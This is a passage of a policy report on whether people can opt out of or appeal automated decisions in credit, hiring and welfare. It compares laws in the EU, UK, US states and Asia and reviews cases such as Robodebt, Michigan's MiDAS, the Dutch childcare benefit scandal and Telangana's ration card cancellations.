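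The United Kingdom has already gone further than the Council's draft. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a statute or explicit consent to fully automate a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Borrowers can therefore challenge an automated refusal, but they usually cannot stop the lender from automating the decision.

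She might not learn this from the regulator. *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, a public guide from the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, describes the old right to prevent automated decisions, below a notice that the guidance is under review. The guide gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, or up to three in some circumstances. A lawful reply could therefore arrive far too late if the seller of a van will wait only a week.

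### Notice and explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR because it includes systems that only assist a human decision-maker. A deployer that uses a listed high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

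Neither provision lets the person refuse the system or requires the deployer to reconsider its decision. People can complain to the authorities that supervise AI products, but those authorities enforce the Act and do not decide loan applications. Under Article 7, the Commission must treat a system as riskier if people cannot opt out of it, yet the Act gives people no right to opt out of the systems listed as high-risk.

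An explanation can still support a challenge under another law. If the lender tells Ruth that an open loan counted against her, she can use the GDPR to have the record corrected and to contest the decision if it was fully automated. The GDPR already requires some explanation of fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. The AI Act's right to an explanation mainly adds protection for people whose cases a human decided with an AI system's help.

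The duty to inform was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The right to an explanation covers the same listed systems, so a refused applicant is unlikely to be able to rely on it before then.

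### California and Colorado

California and Colorado begin applying new rules on 1 January 2027. California's rules, issued by its privacy regulator, cover "automated decisionmaking technology" in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, and the two differ most in which systems they cover.

California's rules cover a system only if it fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with the other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.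 Many loans are also excluded because California's privacy law exempts data already covered by a federal financial privacy law.

Suppose a large landlord in Fresno uses software that rejects prospective tenants without anyone looking at their files. By the time it collects their information, the landlord must tell them about the system, how to opt out, and how it will decide their cases if they do. It must also tell them that retaliation is prohibited. These duties help meet two conditions of meaningful refusal, that people know about the system and that they are not penalised for refusing it. They do less to meet the condition of a comparable decision, because the alternative the landlord describes may still be too slow to secure an apartment.

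The landlord can instead offer rejected tenants an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision, but by then the apartment may be gone. Because each landlord makes this choice, two tenants with the same problem can have different rights.

Under a further exception in California's rules, an employer need not offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system solely to assess their ability to do the job, and if the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers systems that allocate work or set pay. Rejected applicants often want to dispute whether the hiring tool works, but the employer has the evidence and makes the first judgement. Applicants also cannot sue under these rules, because only the state's privacy agency and attorney general can enforce them.

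California legislators have also proposed stronger protection for people who already have jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney followed it with SB 947 in 2026. As introduced, SB 947 would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Like the Platform Work Directive, that version would protect workers even if they never filed a request.

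Colorado's law covers more systems than California's rules but gives people fewer choices before the decision. It applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes the final call. A lender whose officer seriously considers a score could therefore fall outside California's rules and inside Colorado's. Colorado's law also covers insurance, essential government services and public benefits, and has no exemption for small organisations or nonprofits.

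Before a decision, Colorado law only requires a deployer to give notice that it uses the system and say where people can find out more. A prominent public notice is enough. People's other rights begin after an adverse outcome, which can be a refusal, the loss of a service or materially worse terms. The deployer must then describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language, and explain how to request correction and human review.

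The right to correction covers only facts, not predictions or scores. If a landlord's software marks down an applicant because of an eviction that never happened, she can have the eviction record corrected. If the record is accurate but the software predicts badly, she has nothing to correct and depends on the human reviewer to disagree with the prediction.

SB 26-189 does not let her opt out. The Colorado Privacy Act lets consumers opt out of some profiling that leads to significant decisions, but it does not protect people in their role as employees or job applicants. SB 26-189 is part of Colorado's consumer protection law, which the state attorney general enforces. It replaced a law passed in 2024 before that law took effect.

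### Refusing in South Korea and China

Statutes in South Korea and China both explicitly grant a right of refusal. Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The company must then set the decision aside or have a person reconsider it, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. People can use this right only after a decision has been made, so it works more like an appeal than an opt-out.

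The Korean right also has wide exceptions. It does not apply if the company relied on consent, legal authority or contractual necessity, although people can still ask for an explanation or a review. It does not cover automated decisions by government agencies at all.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse to have a company decide solely by automated means if the decision would significantly affect their interests. They can also demand an explanation. This right to refuse has no exception for contracts, so on paper it is one of the broadest rights to avoid a system. But the provision does not specify how the company must decide instead, so someone who refuses could end up with no decision.

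### Are appeals replacing opt-outs?

| Law | Avoiding the system | Contesting the decision | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually no, with limits on the use of sensitive data | Yes | February 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide on suspensions and terminations | Yes, with correction or compensation | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
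| EU AI Act | No | No, only notice and explanation | 2 December 2027 |
| California's rules | Yes, unless the business offers an appeal or an exception applies | Only if the business chooses to offer an appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | Yes, after an adverse outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | Refusal after the decision, with wide exceptions | Explanation or review | March 2024 |
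| China | Yes for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Explanation | November 2021 |

The UK has replaced a right to avoid automated decisions with appeals, and California lets each business offer appeals instead of a way to avoid such decisions. The European Commission's proposal would move the EU in the same direction. Colorado also relies on appeals. PPC Land reports that Kenya's data regulator adopted a similar requirement in 2026, under which challenges go to a person who can reverse the outcome.

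Some laws and proposals go against this trend. The Platform Work Directive requires a human decision from the start, and the Dutch authority imposed its largest fine on Uber for leaving out the human decision. In the United States, the proposed federal SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of profiling used to make decisions about healthcare, housing or employment.

Businesses have a financial reason to prefer appeals to opt-outs. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and the lender refuses 30% of them. If 5% of all applicants opt out, credit officers have 500 cases to decide. If 5% of the refused applicants appeal, they have 150. The lender also avoids paying staff to decide cases that the model would have approved. But some of the saving comes from wrongly refused people who do not appeal.

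Most rights to avoid an AI system no longer apply once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. A lender can have an officer review applications and still use the model's score. Applicants may be better off with this review than with an opt-out if the officer catches mistakes, but if she usually agrees with the model, they have lost the right to refuse it and gained very little. Colorado's law avoids this gap because it also covers systems that only influence a human decision, but it lets people challenge the decision rather than opt out of the system.

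People can use either kind of right only if they know about it. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost eight years after the GDPR took effect, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. For them, a rule that requires a person to decide from the start offers more protection than an opt-out or an appeal, if that person judges at least as well as the machine.

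## Can job applicants avoid automated screening?

Job applicants increasingly face automated screening. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys of US human resources staff in which the share of organisations using AI in human resources rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The software may rank CVs, conduct interviews or score recorded answers, usually before a recruiter meets the applicant.

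### Notice in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year and publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city what the tool will assess and let them request an alternative selection process or an accommodation.

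*Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, described this as a right to request alternative methods. But the city's final rules do not oblige employers to provide an alternative, as Wang and colleagues point out. An employer could therefore explain how to request one and then refuse every request. It can also post the notice in the jobs section of its own website, where someone who applies through a job board may never see it.

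Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how easily applicants could find these documents. They had 155 students search for them at 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other 378 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a screening tool. Others may have decided that their tool was exempt, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Employers make this judgement themselves, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The students' count is therefore poor evidence of how many employers comply, although it is good evidence of what applicants can see.

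The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company may account for several of these potential cases, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

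The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants are also least likely to know that they have grounds to complain in those cases. The department received only two complaints about screening tools in the law's first two years, and three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, so the low number of complaints does not show that applicants were satisfied. The city has promised to adopt most of the state audit's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt).

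### Can rejected applicants get a second look?

Ontario's disclosure rule is simpler. Since January 2026, employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job adverts whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants, however small its role. Wilson (2026), in *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?*, reports the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky's objection that the rule does nothing for applicants the system assesses wrongly. Tsipursky suggests that employers explain a likely rejection and let the candidate respond before it becomes final.

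The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that British applicants have a right to have automated decisions reviewed. In practice, an employer will offer a review only if it recognises that it is making automated decisions.

For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers often believed that their tools only supported human decisions, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. Most of the privacy notices were also too vague to tell candidates how the tools worked or what the consequences might be.

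Some of the ICO's findings were more encouraging. Candidates generally knew they were using an automated tool, since this is obvious to anyone playing an assessment game. Many employers also had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which could serve as the basis for a proper appeal. But the ICO did not study how many candidates used these procedures or succeeded. The employers had also volunteered to talk, and those with worse practices were probably less likely to do so.

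An ICO example helps explain why human review is often limited. A company receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. If a recruiter spent ten minutes on each application, reading them all would take 1,667 hours, or roughly a year of one person's working time. Reviewing appeals would take only about 83 hours if 5% of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants appealed and each review took ten minutes.

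Some rejections fall outside these safeguards. Employers often begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK, and the software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not consider this an automated decision, because the software only enforces a fixed rule. Someone who clicks the wrong box by mistake can therefore only use whatever appeal the employer chooses to offer.

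### The same CV, scored again

An applicant also needs evidence to appeal. Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026, and published the results in July. Its staff opened free trial accounts as an employer and posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (*Technical Annex*, 2026). One staff member then applied to all the legal jobs and another to all the technologist jobs, each using a single truthful CV throughout. Any differences between the scores for one CV had to come from the software.

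According to Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, Talenteria scored the legal CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist CV between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal scored the technologist CV more consistently, rating it a 28% match in eight of ten attempts. But when the staff had ChatGPT write a CV for the same job, Manatal rated identical copies at 55% and 78%. Both platforms tended to score ChatGPT's CVs higher than the originals, even though one of ChatGPT's CVs had a placeholder where the applicant's degree should have been.

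Talenteria also offered video interviews with an AI interviewer. The testers read out the same scripted answers in every session, and their scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

These differences matter most near a threshold. When the testers set Talenteria to reject scores below 6, two of the ten identical legal applications scored too low. A real applicant in that position would have no false record to correct, because eight other people with the same CV would have passed. The filter was also inconsistent, leaving both of those applications unsorted and rejecting some technologist applications but not others with the same score.

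Both platforms assessed candidates by algorithm by default. Recruiters saw a score for each candidate. At the time, they could not edit it, but they could move the candidate to a different folder by hand. Privacy International found nothing on either company's website about how a candidate could challenge a score, but its staff could not test this from the candidate's side with their trial accounts.

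Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since changed its AI models and scoring, and that recruiters could now override a score. It also argued that some variability is to be expected when AI evaluates qualitative material. Manatal did not respond.

Privacy International's test used only two people's CVs and did not compare the software with human recruiters, who are inconsistent too. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), four professional evaluators scored the same 100 candidates, and the correlation between their scores was 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Privacy International's results show that a single score can be partly luck, but not that a person would have been more consistent.

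Random variation also makes discrimination harder to prove. In a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled in 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth. The different results were persuasive evidence of age discrimination because the software applied a fixed age limit. If a tool can score the same CV at 5.5 one day and 7.23 the next, one successful second application proves very little, because the result may have changed by chance.

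### What applicants choose

If few applicants use an opt-out, the rest may not know about it or may not want it. Surveys suggest that many would want it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. People were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system that let them opt out by having a human evaluate them from the start. Offering an appeal to a human raised that likelihood by 16 points. Having a human make the final decision raised it by 27 points, about as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%.

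The experiment also tested whether people valued these protections more when the system made more mistakes. For opt-outs and appeals, the difference was close to zero. If people valued opt-outs only as protection against errors, they should have valued them more when errors were common. They may also value being treated with respect, or they may doubt that an appeal to a careless employer would work. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also presented every protection as having no drawbacks, whereas a real opt-out may involve a wait.

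Applicants for real jobs behaved rather differently. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed the first group, a human recruiter interviewed the second, and applicants in the third could choose between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision.

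| Group | Applications | Received a job offer |
|---|---|---|
| AI interviewer | 40,103 | 9.73% |
| Human interviewer | 13,557 | 8.70% |
| Applicant's choice | 13,396 | about 9.2% |

The third group's figure is the total of 6,319 minus the other groups' offers. Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% picked it. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely than those assigned to a human to start the job, and 17% more likely to still be employed a month later. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

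Low uptake therefore doesn't prove that an employer is obstructing people. Many applicants may prefer the AI, and in this case they had good reason to. But 22% asked for a human, more than four times the 5% uptake assumed in the earlier lending examples. If an employer hiring for similar jobs finds that only 1% opt out, it should check whether applicants noticed the offer before concluding that the other 99% are happy with the AI.

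The way the company offered the choice may have favoured the AI. Applicants could speak to the AI whenever it suited them, even immediately, while interviews with recruiters took longer to arrange. If remote applicants did not choose in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who applied in person, where a recruiter asked them. These were different groups of people, so who or what asked them may not explain the whole gap.

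The experiment also did not test what happens when applicants can avoid software that decides who gets an interview, which is a much bigger step than choosing a human interviewer. Its voice agent only conducted interviews and could not reject anyone on its own. The applicants in the poll may have been concerned mainly about AI's part in the decision itself.

### When the choice counts against people

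An employer could also draw conclusions from an applicant's choice of interviewer. In the experiment, applicants who chose a human did slightly better on the company's tests, averaging 49.8 out of 100 on analytical skills, compared with 47.5 for those who chose the AI. An employer that noticed this might start to treat choosing the AI as a sign of a weaker applicant.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on experimental data, of what happens when applicants can choose between an AI and a human interviewer. If the employer ignores the choice, workers gain overall and the employer loses, because applicants pick the interviewer that makes them look better. If the employer takes the choice into account, stronger applicants gain and weaker ones do worse than if they had been assigned an interviewer at random. This holds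 even when applicants know their choice will be used.

Refusal is meaningful only if people aren't penalized for refusing, but here the penalty would fall on people who accepted the AI, so the condition needs to protect both choices. An employer can protect both by hiding the choice from whoever evaluates the applicant. The company in the experiment partly did this. Recruiters evaluating remote interviews knew when the AI had conducted one, but not whether the applicant had asked for the AI.

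### Leaving the application

When an employer offers no alternative, an applicant who objects to the AI can only withdraw. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a recruitment platform that invited applicants for junior engineering jobs to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. About 75% did not complete it. Two of the four authors work for the company that runs the platform.

Avery and colleagues advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to click a link confirming their interest, have a live video call with a person, or record answers to set questions. The researchers told the last group whether AI or people would evaluate their answers. The results suggest it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of applicants refused to deal with an AI.

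| Next step | Approximate share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
| Live video call with a person | 68% |
| Audio recording, evaluated by people | 44% |
| Audio recording, evaluated by AI | 42% |
| Video recording, evaluated by people | 39% |
| Video recording, evaluated by AI | 36% |

Having to record answers drove away far more applicants than the prospect of an AI evaluator. Dropout rates under AI and human evaluation differed by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, people considered recorded interviews less fair than live ones and assumed that employers using them had invited more competitors. Dropout rates therefore can't be used as opt-out rates, because they mostly reflect how people feel about the whole procedure.

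Some strong, interested candidates also leave when asked for a recording. Among the top tenth of applicants by CV score, 92% of those who only had to click a link continued, compared with 44% of those asked for a recording. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recording, but equally likely to click the link.

Those who stayed may have been better off with the AI evaluator. Its scores generally predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the human evaluators' scores did, and it scored women and underrepresented minorities higher than the humans did. This supports Huq's warning that a human alternative can be worse. The problem for applicants was the recorded interview, which they would still have faced with a human evaluator.

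### Claims in court

An applicant who can neither avoid a screening tool nor appeal its result may still sue. Three disputes in the United States test different legal routes, and the factual claims in each are largely allegations.

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The ruling matters to applicants because they usually have no dealings with a developer, and suing 100 employers separately would be impractical.

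In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, and in July she included people screened by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired. She did not decide in either order whether the software discriminates. Workday said in a filing that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period covered, so the collective could be very large. But applicants have to opt in, and they may not know that Workday's tools were involved in their rejection.

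The suit against Eightfold, another recruitment software company, could give applicants rights before they are rejected. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed it in California in January 2026. They argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that covers credit files and background checks. If a court agreed, an employer would need an applicant's written permission to obtain a score. Before rejecting her because of the score, the employer would have to give her a copy and a chance to dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies the claims and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

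Even a victory would not guarantee a way to avoid the score, because an employer could decline to consider anyone who withheld permission. A right to dispute mistakes would also not help much against random variation in the scores.

Disabled applicants have a stronger claim to an alternative, since federal law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint with state and federal agencies on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. The complaint alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a video interview on HireVue's platform, then denied her the promotion and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies deny wrongdoing, and HireVue says that Intuit did not use its AI assessment in that interview. If so, the case is about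 inaccessible software rather than automated scoring, but the alleged refusal would still have left her without the alternative she requested.

### How many opt-outs are real?

Showing that an opt-out works requires following the applicants who use it and checking whether they get a comparable decision, in time and without a penalty. The New York students looked for notices, the Comptroller examined enforcement, and the ICO asked employers about their procedures, but none of them followed applicants' requests through to a hiring decision. Local Law 144 does not require employers to report how many people ask for an alternative or how many receive one.

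These investigations therefore can't be used to estimate what share of employers' opt-outs are meaningful. Some employers may well handle requests properly, so it would be wrong to assume the share is zero, or to count each of the 13 notices in New York as a working opt-out. California's new rules may not produce much better evidence, since many hiring tools could qualify for an exception.

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment comes closest to giving many applicants a real choice. About 2,800 applicants chose a human interviewer, and the company considered them for the same jobs as everyone else. They knew about the choice and paid nothing for it, though they probably waited longer. But the experiment involved only one company, which was taking part in research, and applicants could avoid only an AI interviewer.

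European regulators may collect better evidence in 2027. The EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for their next coordinated enforcement action, which will examine candidates' right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and their access to their data. *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 article by the compliance company Privacy Track, reports that national authorities will take part voluntarily and have not yet published a common method. The authorities could ask employers how many candidates requested a human decision, how long each waited and how many were then invited to an interview. If they ask only for written policies, they will learn little more than the ICO did.

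## Can benefit claimants avoid or reverse automated decisions?

Someone who loses her job can usually claim unemployment benefit from only one agency, though she can apply to many employers. If the agency's software misjudges her, she cannot apply to another, and the agency loses no revenue when she gives up. If she has 300 euros in the bank and rent due on Friday, she also cannot wait six weeks for a caseworker, even one who would decide more accurately. Agencies can make payment conditional on checks, so she may not get the benefit if she refuses one.

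Governments have some reason to deny claimants an opt-out, because many welfare systems are meant to detect overpayments and fraud, and claimants hiding either would be the most likely to opt out. Claimants therefore depend mainly on contesting decisions afterwards. In Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the Indian state of Telangana, correcting the systems' mistakes took years. The four systems ranged from a simple formula to machine learning, and all began before 2020.

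### Robodebt

Australia used its Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had received too much in benefits. Their entitlement depended on their fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's records showed only annual earnings. If someone did not supply payslips or similar evidence, the software divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

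Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while unemployed. The software averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, so it counts A$1,000 of income for each fortnight she was unemployed. It then calculates a debt from A$13,000 of income she did not have while claiming.

Claimants under Australia's Robodebt scheme could not opt out of having their reported income compared with tax records. They could prevent income averaging by finding payslips, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. Before Robodebt, staff investigated discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for records. The scheme moved that work to claimants, many of whom could not do it.

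In its 2021 judgment on the first class action settlement, Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have owed something, but the government could not determine by averaging who did or how much.

People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside a debt because average income did not prove what the person had earned in any particular fortnight. He decided four more cases the same way that year. The department accepted these losses without appealing and kept using income averaging on everyone else. It could do so because the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished and settled only the individual case. An appeal by the department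 might have produced a public ruling that other claimants could use.

The scheme continued for another 32 months. In November 2019 the government conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt calculated by averaging was not valid. Carney's rulings had been right, and appealing had worked for the people whose cases he heard, but contestability in the narrow sense did not help claimants who had not appealed.

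The government began refunding the debts in 2020. The first class action distributed about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that this settlement came before a Royal Commission uncovered more about how officials had run the scheme. Lawyers for the claimants appealed against the settlement in September 2024. In 2025 the government agreed to a new settlement providing another A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a higher total of A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs.

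About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each, although individual payments will differ. Anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 gets nothing. The 2021 judgment involved 433,000 people, more than three times as many as registered. Some of them may not have been eligible, but the deadline probably excluded some who were. Services Australia sent notices directly to eligible people, so it already knew who many of them were and could have spared them from having to register.

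A lump sum paid as compensation may count as income and reduce a claimant's next benefit payment. To prevent this, Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026) in September 2026, which exempts the robodebt payouts from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The class action's funder had meanwhile gone to the appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

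### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could create a discrepancy by averaging income, in this case over a quarter. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within ten days, the software could issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing the case.

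People could not avoid MiDAS by leaving the benefit system, because it also examined old claims. Former claimants were especially exposed because the agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

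The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these come to about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The cases staff handled may have differed from the rest, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how many mistakes the staff caught. But a 44% error rate is far too high for an accusation of fraud, and it suggests many staff did little to question the software.

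Claimants had only 30 days to appeal, so someone who never saw the letter would miss the deadline. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015. It agreed to the wider review when it settled a federal lawsuit in 2017, and by August of that year it had refunded about $21 million. A second lawsuit sought damages for what claimants had lost in the meantime. The state first argued that they had sued too late, then that they could not sue it for damages at all. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, seven years after the claimants filed the case.

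### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to estimate how likely each application was to contain mistakes, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff did not know why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the model.

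The scores determined whom the administration checked, but a harsh reading of the law caused much of the damage. If a parent received 10,000 euros in a year and could not prove she had paid the last 300 euros of her own share of the fees, the administration could demand the whole 10,000 back. Officials also pursued entire childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects. A parent could avoid this only by giving up the benefit and paying the full cost of childcare, which might mean giving up work.

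Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. More than 60,000 people eventually applied for compensation, and the government has recognised over 40,000 of them as victims. These figures cover the whole scandal and don't isolate the parents harmed by the model itself.

Dutch parents could object to a demand and then go to court, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax administration's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so even a prompt, independent appeal could fail to help them. The national ombudsman recommended compensation for more than 200 families in August 2017 but had no power to order it. In Australia, the tribunal rejected the government's method, but the department kept using it.

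The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each recognised parent at least 30,000 euros. Parents who had lost more had to prove it, and many of their claims took years to assess. The data protection authority (AP) fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for its unlawful use of nationality data.

### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

Telangana's government uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare, including subsidised food. It searches government databases for records that seem to belong to the same person, even if the name or address is spelled differently. From these records it builds a profile that may show, for example, that a family owns a car and is too well off for a ration card.

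This can go wrong when two people have similar names. In January 2024, Al Jazeera published an investigation with The Reporters' Collective, an Indian journalism group, into cases including that of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. She lost her right to subsidised food after the system confused her husband, Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The mistake was in linking her details to someone else's car, so the details themselves could all have been correct.

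Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, according to the investigation. It did not notify the families first, so they could not object or opt out. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court, hearing a petition from the activist S.Q. Masood, ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards through home visits.

In the recheck, the state received 491,899 requests and had processed 205,734 of them by July 2022. It found that 15,471 of the families whose requests it had processed, or 7.5%, were entitled to a card after all.

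If the same share applied to every cancelled card, roughly 140,000 cancellations would have been wrong. This estimate is uncertain because families who knew they still qualified had more reason to ask for a recheck, which would make 7.5% too high for the whole group. But other families may have moved away or never heard about the recheck. Al Jazeera also found officials who trusted the database over the evidence in front of them, so some families who failed the recheck may have been entitled too. The 15,471 confirmed mistakes are therefore a minimum. Restoring a card gives a family future rations but doesn't replace the food it missed.

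### Should payments continue during a review?

| Case | Start | What changed the practice | Main repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Government's concession in court, November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, then A$475 million approved in 2026 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Agency's own decision during litigation and public criticism, August 2015 | About $21 million in refunds by 2017, then $20 million in 2022 |
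| Dutch childcare benefit | Risk model from 2013 | New reading of the law by the highest administrative court, October 2019 | At least 30,000 euros per recognised parent |
| Samagra Vedika | Cancellations from 2014 | Supreme Court order, April 2022 | Restored ration cards |

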